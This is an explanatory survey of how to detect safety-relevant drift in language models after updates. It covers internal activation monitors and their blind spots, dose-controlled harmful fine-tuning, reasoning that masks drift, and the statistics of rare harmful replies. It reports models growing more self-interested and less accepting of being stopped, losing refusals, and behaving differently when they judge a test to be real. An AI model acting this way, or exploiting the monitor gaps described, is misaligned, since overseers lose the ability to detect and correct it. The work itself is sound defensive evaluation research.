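Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated drift with 10,000 online comments and two Qwen models. They represented each comment as an embedding, a vector taken from the model's activations and scaled to a length of 1. They fitted a classifier to the original embeddings, then altered the embeddings and tested the classifier without refitting it. Its AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it was more than 80% confident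 in 72% of its wrong answers.

The classifier gives each embedding z a score s = w · z + b and estimates the probability that the comment is toxic as 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 3 gives a 95% probability that the comment is toxic. If drift lowers that score to −3, the classifier is still 95% confident, but now it labels the same comment harmless. A dashboard of average confidence would not show the mistake, so a team needs fresh labeled examples after each update.

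The artificial drift in this experiment was larger than the researchers describe. They equate a drift setting of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but in their main test they added random noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers. With 896 numbers, the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

The paper also reports near-random results after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. Adding the same vector should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUC almost unchanged, so the described method does not explain this result. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that real updates may cause different drift. The experiment illustrates silent failure well, but it does not show how often real updates cause it.

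Nghiem and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested their monitor on models that had really changed:

| Change since fitting the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Reworded prompts for finding the trait directions | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights instead of LoRA | 21.7% |
| A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100%, or 16.4% after refitting |
| A model that was already misaligned before fine-tuning | 100% |

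After all weights were fine-tuned, the monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones with an AUC of 0.93. As with the mammogram system in London, the cutoff was no longer suitable even though the ranking was still good. A lower cutoff would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed new behavioral tests to find that cutoff.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who re-baselines, because the monitor measures movement away from the starting model, and a model that starts out misaligned may have little further to move. Refitting the monitor did not help much, as it then flagged every checkpoint at the usual 6% threshold.

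### Refitting without losing the comparison

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers with every model update. This keeps the classifiers accurate but makes their readings harder to compare over time. If the old classifier flagged 1.0% of conversations in March and a retrained one flags 1.6% in April, after a model update, either the conversations have become worse or the new classifier is more sensitive.

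The developer can find out by having the new model read the March transcripts and applying the refitted classifier to the resulting activations. If the classifier flags 1.6% of those transcripts too, it accounts for the rise. If it flags 1.0%, the April conversations are different. This test works because a model can process text that it did not write. It is less suitable for classifiers that monitor a model's activations while it writes its own reply, since the new model would have written a different one.

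Trait directions raise a similar problem. Suppose an update makes a model more power-seeking regardless of the system prompt. The averages h⁺ and h⁻ may then move together, so directions computed from the new model look just like the old ones. If the developer also uses the new model as the baseline, measured drift resets to zero and the record no longer shows the shift. Keeping the original model and its directions as a second reference preserves that record, but the developer has to check with labeled tests that the old directions still predict behavior.

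### What internal monitors can miss

All these methods need access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API does not give.

A fixed list of traits also limits what a monitor can detect, and the traits' names don't reliably show what it will miss. In tests by Nghiem and colleagues, monitoring the honesty direction alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while monitoring harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness together missed 29%, including every dangerous checkpoint of Llama. The researchers warn against treating the seven directions as separate measurements of seven traits.

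The success of a single direction suggests that emergent misalignment affects many traits at once. A narrower change could be much harder to detect. If an update alters the activations on only one of the 115 neutral prompts, the average moves by less than 1% of that change. If a hidden trigger appears in none of the prompts, the average may not move at all. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden behavior, and models that recognize tests, to future work.

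Newer tools do not require anyone to name the traits first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanation. The descriptions can therefore be wrong, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

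*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, attributes the growing interest in tools that monitor internal activations partly to newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so that monitors that read only their words may catch less. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now, an internal alarm is a good reason to run a full behavioral test, but such tests are still needed when no alarm goes off.

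## Models fine-tuned on measured amounts of harmful data

Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can cause emergent misalignment. Behavioral tests can easily miss it. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), versions of GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

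Harmless training can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests whose answers were rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies one way this can happen, in which a model learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse and then becomes more likely to answer harmful ones.

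A developer who fine-tunes a model needs to know whether its behavior has changed and how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan addresses both questions in the October 2026 drift study. The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tests whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

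### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Each main training set contained 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan varied the dose, the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from 0% to 100% and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. Any difference between versions of the same model trained at different doses should therefore come from the harmful answers.

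The reference is the model trained only on correct advice, not the original model. Even fine-tuning on correct advice weakened the models' safeguards. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Using the original model as the reference would have included that loss in the measured effect of the harmful answers. But a company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model should also compare it with the original, because the loss affects users whatever its cause.

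The test covers three kinds of behavior. Thirty questions ask whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs (self-interest), and thirty ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified (oversight). Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labels each reply as aligned or not. Drift is the difference in the share of aligned replies between a fine-tuned model and the reference, comparing their replies to the same wording.

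### How small a change the test can detect

As a null test, each version answered every question twice. Any grader bias affects both sets of replies equally, so the true difference between them is zero. On self-interest, across 40 combinations of model and settings, the difference averaged 0.6 points when positive and negative values were allowed to cancel, and its typical size was about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 combinations, which is what chance would produce.

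The null test does not cover every source of noise. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different servers, its results varied by up to about 3 points. With reasoning on, the study compares most doses with a reference from another server. Training also adds variation. Two Llama models trained on the same harmful data, but with a different random order or random start, drifted by 30.6 and 25.3 points.

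Kaplan's earlier paper includes a second null test, which checks the software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and the main model accepts or replaces each token, using a rule that in theory leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. If the answers still get better or worse, the software probably has a defect. The test exposed two defects during development, and a company that often changes its serving software could also use it to find them.

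The smallest drift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. At the 5% level, a two-sided test raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to pass that line, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. These are some of the values, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
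|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose and reference | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose and reference | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, reference and original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With 30 questions, Kaplan can detect a self-interest drift of 8 points in the second row. Detecting a drift of 4 points would take 120 questions, because halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many. The test is least sensitive to changes in how often a model refuses harmful requests, which may matter most for safety. For example, with reasoning on, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct advice, a drop too small to distinguish from noise in the study.

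Kaplan also found that the grader accounts for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, so a perfect grader would narrow the confidence intervals by at most about 8%. Most of the variability comes from the models, which answer differently each time.

Collecting more answers to the same questions would not always narrow the interval much, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. In the comparison of Qwen's 100% dose with the reference, with reasoning off, this similarity tripled the variance of the result. Based on that figure, doubling the number of answers per question would narrow the interval by roughly 7%, while doubling the number of questions would narrow it by 29%. To account for this similarity, Kaplan calculates the intervals by resampling whole questions rather than individual answers.

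### Reasoning on and reasoning off

The results for Qwen depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. In this table, drift is in percentage points, and a negative number means fewer aligned replies than the reference gave:

| Dose of harmful answers | Self-interest drift, Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest drift, Llama | Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, Qwen, as a share of its shift at 100% |
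|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the 75% dose produced no detectable drift in self-interest. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned replies 30.4 points less often than the reference. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice also caused drift, by 41 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen with reasoning on, though the Qwen result is marginal.

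The internal readings, which use the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues, rose steadily with the amount of harmful data. Kaplan took them on the prompt with reasoning off, so they unsurprisingly match the behavior in that setting. They also changed with harmless training. Training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and the harmful answers then added only about half that shift. A developer who compared the readings only with those of the original model could easily raise a false alarm.

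### What "no drift" means

When the test detects no drift, Kaplan calculates how large a drift it could have missed. For Qwen's 75% dose with reasoning on, the 90% confidence interval for self-interest drift runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points. The smallest symmetric range around zero that contains this interval is ±2.9 points, which Kaplan calls the equivalence bound. Kaplan uses a 90% interval instead of 95% because the claim that drift is within the bound combines two one-sided tests, one for a loss and one for a gain, each at the 5% level.

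At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, the measured drift of −4.7 points is not significant either, but the interval reaches −9.2. A developer who cannot tolerate a loss of five points could therefore accept the first result but not this one.

In the earlier paper, Kaplan decided before the experiment what difference would be small enough to ignore. The drift study computes its bounds afterward, which is weaker because a researcher who has seen the results can choose a standard that the results meet. Reporting the whole interval reduces this problem because readers can apply their own standard.

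The bound of ±2.9 points is also too narrow. It leaves out the variation of up to 3 points between servers, and it depends on how the study treated unfinished replies. When Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again, up to three times. In a later experiment, Kaplan stopped the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. With this method, the 75% dose produced a detectable drift of 4.4 points. Runs that reached the limit seemed to show more drift than runs that finished, so discarding them may have hidden some of the drift.

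### Why reasoning might hide the shift

Even a little reasoning hides most of the change. At the 75% dose, self-interest drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was complete. Kaplan considers three explanations, and more than one could be true.

The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed how Qwen answers directly more than how it answers after reasoning. To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, drift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler, and 4.7 when the model wrote its own reasoning. The effect of the filler is uncertain, since only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was significant. But the explanation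 based on the format of the training examples also fits the results of Dubiński and colleagues, whose models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training data. Training on the same harmful answers with reasoning included would test this explanation directly.

Another possibility is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the model's original safety training, which would explain why real reasoning hides more than filler does. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give some reason to doubt this. They used four models' activations at the first token of reasoning to predict whether each model would refuse a request, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. But they studied refusals in models that had not been fine-tuned on harmful data, so reasoning may have more to correct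 in Kaplan's models.

The last explanation is a ceiling effect. With reasoning on, the reference model already gives aligned replies to 97% of the self-interest questions, so differences near the top of the scale look small. With reasoning off, the 75% dose cut the odds of an aligned reply (aligned replies divided by all others) about fivefold. The same cut with reasoning on would lower the aligned share by roughly 12 points, but the measured fall was 1.2 points. The ceiling could therefore explain much of the gap between the two settings, but not all.

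Kaplan found little sign that Qwen reached a self-interested position in its reasoning and then concealed it in its answer. At the 75% dose, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. This check is coarse, because the grader read only the last 4,000 characters of the reasoning and Kaplan had validated the grader only on answers.

### Which settings to test

Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a model can pass a safety test in one setting and misbehave in the setting that customers use. The reference has to specify the reasoning setting, the token limit and how to treat unfinished replies. The developer should repeat the comparison in every available setting.

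Testing only with reasoning off would not be enough. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights. The increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models.

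### Changes that an overall score misses

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior fell by 2.6 points at the 100% dose, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study because a behavior chosen for its large shift often shifts less when measured again. Self-interest did worsen less in the main study, by 12 points.

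Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a larger study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviors with reasoning off. They also asked the models the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. The misalignment rate on those questions was a fairly good guide to the total amount of change but not to its kind. After training on insecure code, the rate was zero, even though discrimination had increased by 18% of the distance to the worst possible score.

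A good score on the task can also be misleading. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B to judge when a question requires treating demographic groups differently. The model's accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but some of its explanations became more harmful. Developers therefore need to measure each behavior that matters separately, with enough questions for each.

### When the grader's errors cancel

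When the same grader judges both versions of a model, constant grading errors create no false drift, but they shrink real drift. Suppose a grader catches 80% of misaligned replies and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. If the true misaligned share rises from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises from 17% to 24%, which is 7 points instead of 10. Kaplan argues that a grader need not be more capable than the model it grades because constant errors cancel, but this is only partly right. Kaplan's grader for medical advice recognized only 77% of known harmful answers, so the harmful shares in the table are probably too low.

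Errors that change between versions are more serious. If an update alters the model's style so that the same grader wrongly flags only 5% of aligned replies, the measured share falls from 17% to 12.5% even though the model's behavior has not changed. The null test would not reveal this, because it compares two sets of replies from the same version.

Replies that misread the question created a risk of this kind, because the grader still had to label them. When Kaplan repeated the analysis without these replies, the drift for Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning off fell from 30.4 to 27.5 points. The main results held, but three marginal ones were no longer significant.

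Kaplan also says the main grader comes from a different model family than both tested models, but it is a Llama model, like one of them. The main self-interest results held up with a second grader, from DeepSeek, so the overlap probably did not affect them much.

### How far the results apply

Kaplan tested two models with eight to nine billion weights, but models differ greatly in how they respond to harmful training. Domingues and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The low figure for Qwen3.8 may not reflect a general resistance to harmful training, because their fine-tuning method left part of the model's unusual architecture unchanged.

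Most doses had only one training run, so it is uncertain where between 75% and 90% drift appears with reasoning on. Kaplan cites an experiment by James Chua and colleagues, who trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, entirely on harmful medical advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. They did not test intermediate doses, so it is unknown whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models.

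Kaplan, the study's only author, decided which answers counted as aligned. The code and labels are public, so other researchers can check the analysis, but most of the replies are available only on request.

The drift in this study was also deliberate, so the researchers could train a matched reference without the harmful data. A customer who receives an updated model cannot do this. The customer can still compare the old and new versions on the same questions, but the result will combine the effects of everything the provider changed.

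Two AI judges rated how likely the questions were to come from a test rather than a real user, giving them an average of 6 out of 7. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not show more or less drift than the others, which suggests that models recognizing a test did not distort these results. But Kaplan did not study models that hide drift on purpose. Questions from real conversations, like those OpenAI replays before a release, would be better for testing such models.

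## How much data it takes to detect a change in a rare behavior

Kaplan's tests could detect changes of a few percentage points at best, but many harmful behaviors are far rarer. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies about extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. Neither average scores nor the PSI would detect such a rise, so the team has to count harmful responses directly, and a sample may contain very few.

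### The sample size for a tenfold rise

Suppose an update raises the rate of a harmful behavior from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the team knows the old rate exactly and has a perfect grader. The number of harmful responses in n independent ones approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean λ is n times the rate:

P(k harmful responses) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With 30,000 responses, λ is 0.3 at the old rate and 3 at the new one. If the alarm goes off at two or more harmful responses, then

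false-alarm rate = 1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3) = 3.7%,

power = 1 − e^(−3) × (1 + 3) = 80%.

The calculation depends only on the mean counts, so it also works for other tenfold rises. For example, detecting a rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million takes 3 million responses.

A mere doubling is much harder to detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the normal approximation gives

n = (1.645√p₀ + 0.84√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

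where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. With p₀ = 0.00001 and p₁ = 0.00002, n is about 800,000. A sample of that size contains 8 harmful responses on average at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The exact Poisson figures are slightly less favorable. An alarm at 13 gives 81% power but a 6.4% false-alarm rate, and keeping that rate below 5% takes a little over 900,000 responses.

A team rarely knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of the old version's responses, it needs about 93,000 responses from each version to detect the tenfold rise.

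Similar prompts further increase the number of responses needed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the correction factor as 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m related prompts whose results have correlation ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 30,000 responses provide about as much information as 16,000 independent ones.

### What a clean sample rules out

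If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of seeing none in n responses is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a sample of n responses contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication.

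If none of 30,000 responses are harmful, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, so the sample cannot quite rule out the tenfold rise. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses with no harmful ones among them.

A sample of 30,000 responses with no failures is still evidence that the rate has not changed. It has a 74% chance of occurring at the old rate and a 5% chance at the new one, so it is about 15 times as likely at the old rate. Typical safety benchmarks are much too small to provide such evidence. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce no failures on a test of that size 95% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce none 99.5% of the time.

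The same benchmark is large enough to detect common behaviors. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and asks laboratories to state which harm rates their results can rule out.

### The scale of large deployments

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With one response per message, there would be 25,000 harmful responses a day if 1 in 100,000 were harmful, and 250,000 if 1 in 10,000 were. The volume is probably higher now, since OpenAI had passed a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

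At the 2025 volume, 30,000 responses arrive in about a second and 800,000 in about half a minute. After release, a company of this size therefore has enough responses, and the obstacle is grading them. Before release, the company has to generate the responses itself, and OpenAI says it could not expect its replay method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A small company whose chatbot gives 1,000 responses a day would need a month to collect 30,000 and more than two years to collect 800,000.

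### Grader errors

A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses seems accurate, but it makes the tenfold rise very hard to detect. Even if it catches every harmful response, the shares it flags are

old version: 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.00101,

new version: 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00110.

The formula for the doubling then gives

n = (1.645√0.00101 + 0.84√0.00110)² / 0.00009² ≈ 800,000.

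The grader's mistakes raise the number of responses needed from 30,000 to about 800,000. In a sample of that size, the grader flags an average of 808 responses from the old version, 8 of them harmful, and 880 from the new version, 80 of them harmful. Medical tests for rare conditions have the same problem. In an example from *The First Positive* (2022), a condition affects 1 person in 250,000 and a test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 13,000, so only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

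A tiny change in the grader's error rate can also look like the tenfold rise. If the grader starts to flag 0.109% of harmless responses instead of 0.1%, the number of flags rises just as much, even though harmful responses are no more common.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which rearranges the label-shift formula to give

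true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If the grader flags 0.11% of responses and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and perfect sensitivity, the correction gives the true rate of 0.01%. But the team has to estimate the false-positive rate from human-labeled responses. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 harmless responses, that estimate has a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, three times the rate the team wants to measure. Reducing the error to 0.003 points would take about 1.1 million labels, so the correction is impractical here, although it is useful for common behaviors.

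Adding a second stage of grading, in which a person reviews the flagged responses, works much better. In 30,000 responses, the automated grader wrongly flags about 30 and correctly flags an average of 0.3 at the old rate or 3 at the new one. If the reviewer judges all of these correctly, the original figures of 80% power and 3.7% false alarms apply again. Even if the reviewer mistakenly confirms 1% of the wrong flags, about 39,000 responses are enough, with an alarm at three confirmed cases.

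*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard at Pinterest. When the measured share of views going to forbidden content rises enough to trigger an alert, the company has its AI grader relabel the same sample. Experts then check the items that affect the estimate most before anyone accepts the rise as real.

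Human review of flagged responses cannot recover harmful ones that the first grader missed. If the grader catches only a fifth of harmful responses, the team needs 150,000 responses instead of 30,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated grader of customer-transaction agents caught about a fifth of failure patterns, and warns that a near-zero flag rate from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate.

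A team can estimate how many harmful responses its grader misses by mixing in known ones, for instance from models trained on known amounts of harmful data. It can also make the first-pass grader stricter. If that grader flagged 1% of harmless responses, a person would have about 300 to read per 30,000, which is still manageable.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Stratified sampling divides conversations into groups, takes more responses from the riskier groups, and then weights the results to match real use. If group h makes up a share W_h of all responses, and k_h of the n_h responses sampled from it are harmful, the estimated overall rate is

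Σ W_h k_h / n_h.

Suppose a classifier puts 1% of conversations in a risky group and all the harmful responses occur there. If an update raises the rate within that group from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, 300 responses from the group contain an average of 0.3 harmful ones before the update and 3 after it. The team would need 30,000 responses sampled from all conversations to get the same averages.

The method can fail badly if the classifier is wrong about where the risk is. Suppose the team takes 5,000 responses from each group, but the update's extra failures all occur in the supposedly safe group. The sample has a 63% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate does not rise. If it contains one, that response adds 0.99/5,000, or about 2 in 10,000, to the estimate, which makes it twice the true rate. The estimator is correct on average, but an individual estimate is likely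 to be far off.

Even a small share of harmful responses outside the risky group removes most of the benefit of oversampling that group. If 10% of harmful responses come from the supposedly safe group, the best estimate of the overall rate comes from drawing 77% of the sample from that group. This design needs about a sixth as many responses as a random sample, compared with a hundredth if all harmful responses came from the risky group.

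Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of the method. Pinterest samples each item with a probability that depends on its number of views and a risk score, with a small constant added so that every item can be sampled. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of that probability. For three policies, this sampling raised the share of violations in the samples 6-fold to 11-fold.

In their simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but relying on it too heavily widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. Making the score less accurate did not bias the estimate but widened the interval by up to 63%. The team should therefore check the risk score after an update, since it can go out of date like any other model.

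### Making rare replies more common

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to one particular prompt. They alter a copy of the model by shifting its activations toward harmful behavior, then sample replies from the copy. If P(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x and Q(x) is the altered copy's, the estimate from n replies is

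(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful replies.

As a simplified example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it once in ten. About 50 of 500 replies from the copy will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 replies had come from the original model, probably none would have been harmful.

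The researchers tested the method on small open models and matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate the risk if the original model fails in ways that the altered copy rarely does, because the sample will usually miss those failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written replies that seem more likely to end in harm.

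Angell and colleagues also show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it uses only one reply per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when they took its most probable reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 replies per request. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and about 1 in 700 with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when other users phrase the same request differently.

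### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A team can also use the prompts that came closest to causing a failure to predict what will happen on a much larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

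which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend the line. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that a share 1/n of prompts should exceed. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. Here is a made-up example in which the factor is 1.5:

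| Prompts per one this dangerous | −ln p | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Even if the team saw no harmful replies in its test of 1,000 prompts, it can forecast that the worst prompt among 100,000 will produce one fairly often.

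Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

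Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The forecasts were also fairly accurate in a smaller test with repeated sampling. Importance sampling could reduce the compute such tests need.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Ten points are only a weak test of the second assumption, and a line fitted to ordinary requests cannot predict a failure whose trigger appears in none of them. A tenfold forecast error is also a problem for drift detection because it is as large as the change in the example. Running both versions on the same prompts might cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

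### Targeted probes

A targeted probe is a prompt that testers write to bring out a particular behavior. Suppose a set of probes gets a harmful response 0.5% of the time from the old version and 5% of the time from the new one. Sixty probes draw an average of 0.3 harmful responses from the old version and 3 from the new one, so they detect the change as well as 30,000 random conversations.

Probes are useful only if they separate good models from bad ones. Kaur gives the example of an expert red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because an expert who adapts each prompt to the last answer does not produce independent results.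 To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, the testers need a model known to have the dangerous behavior.

A change in the response to probes does not show how often the behavior occurs in real use, since the behavior may have become more common only on the probes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too unlikely ever to occur in practice and miss others because it tests the wrong inputs.

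### Three kinds of rarity

A rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise in different ways. A model might have a small chance of failing on every prompt. It might fail every time in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 conversations. Or it might misbehave only when it classifies a situation as real rather than a test, so the behavior would be rare or absent in tests regardless of how often it occurs in use.

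| Method | Random failures on any prompt | Failures tied to rare contexts | Behavior only when the model takes the situation to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many replies to a few prompts | Works | Usually misses the context | Fails if the model recognizes the test |
| Importance sampling of replies | Works with fewer replies | Works only if the context is among the prompts | The altered copy may not behave like the original in real use |
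| A large random sample of real conversations | Works | Works if the sample is large enough | Works on live traffic; replay helps if it is realistic |
| Oversampling risky conversations | Little benefit | Works well if the risk score is right | Works on live traffic if the risk score is right |
| Forecasting from the highest scores | Unnecessary if all prompts are equally risky | Works if the test prompts show the start of the pattern | Fails if test scores do not reflect real use |
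| Targeted probes | Little benefit unless they raise the failure rate | Work well if testers think of the context | Work only if the probes seem real |

The distinction changes how a team should allocate 30,000 responses across prompts. If failures are random, 300 responses to each of 100 prompts are as good as one response to each of 30,000. If the model fails only in a context that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the 100 prompts have a 1% chance of including that context, while the 30,000 have a 95% chance.

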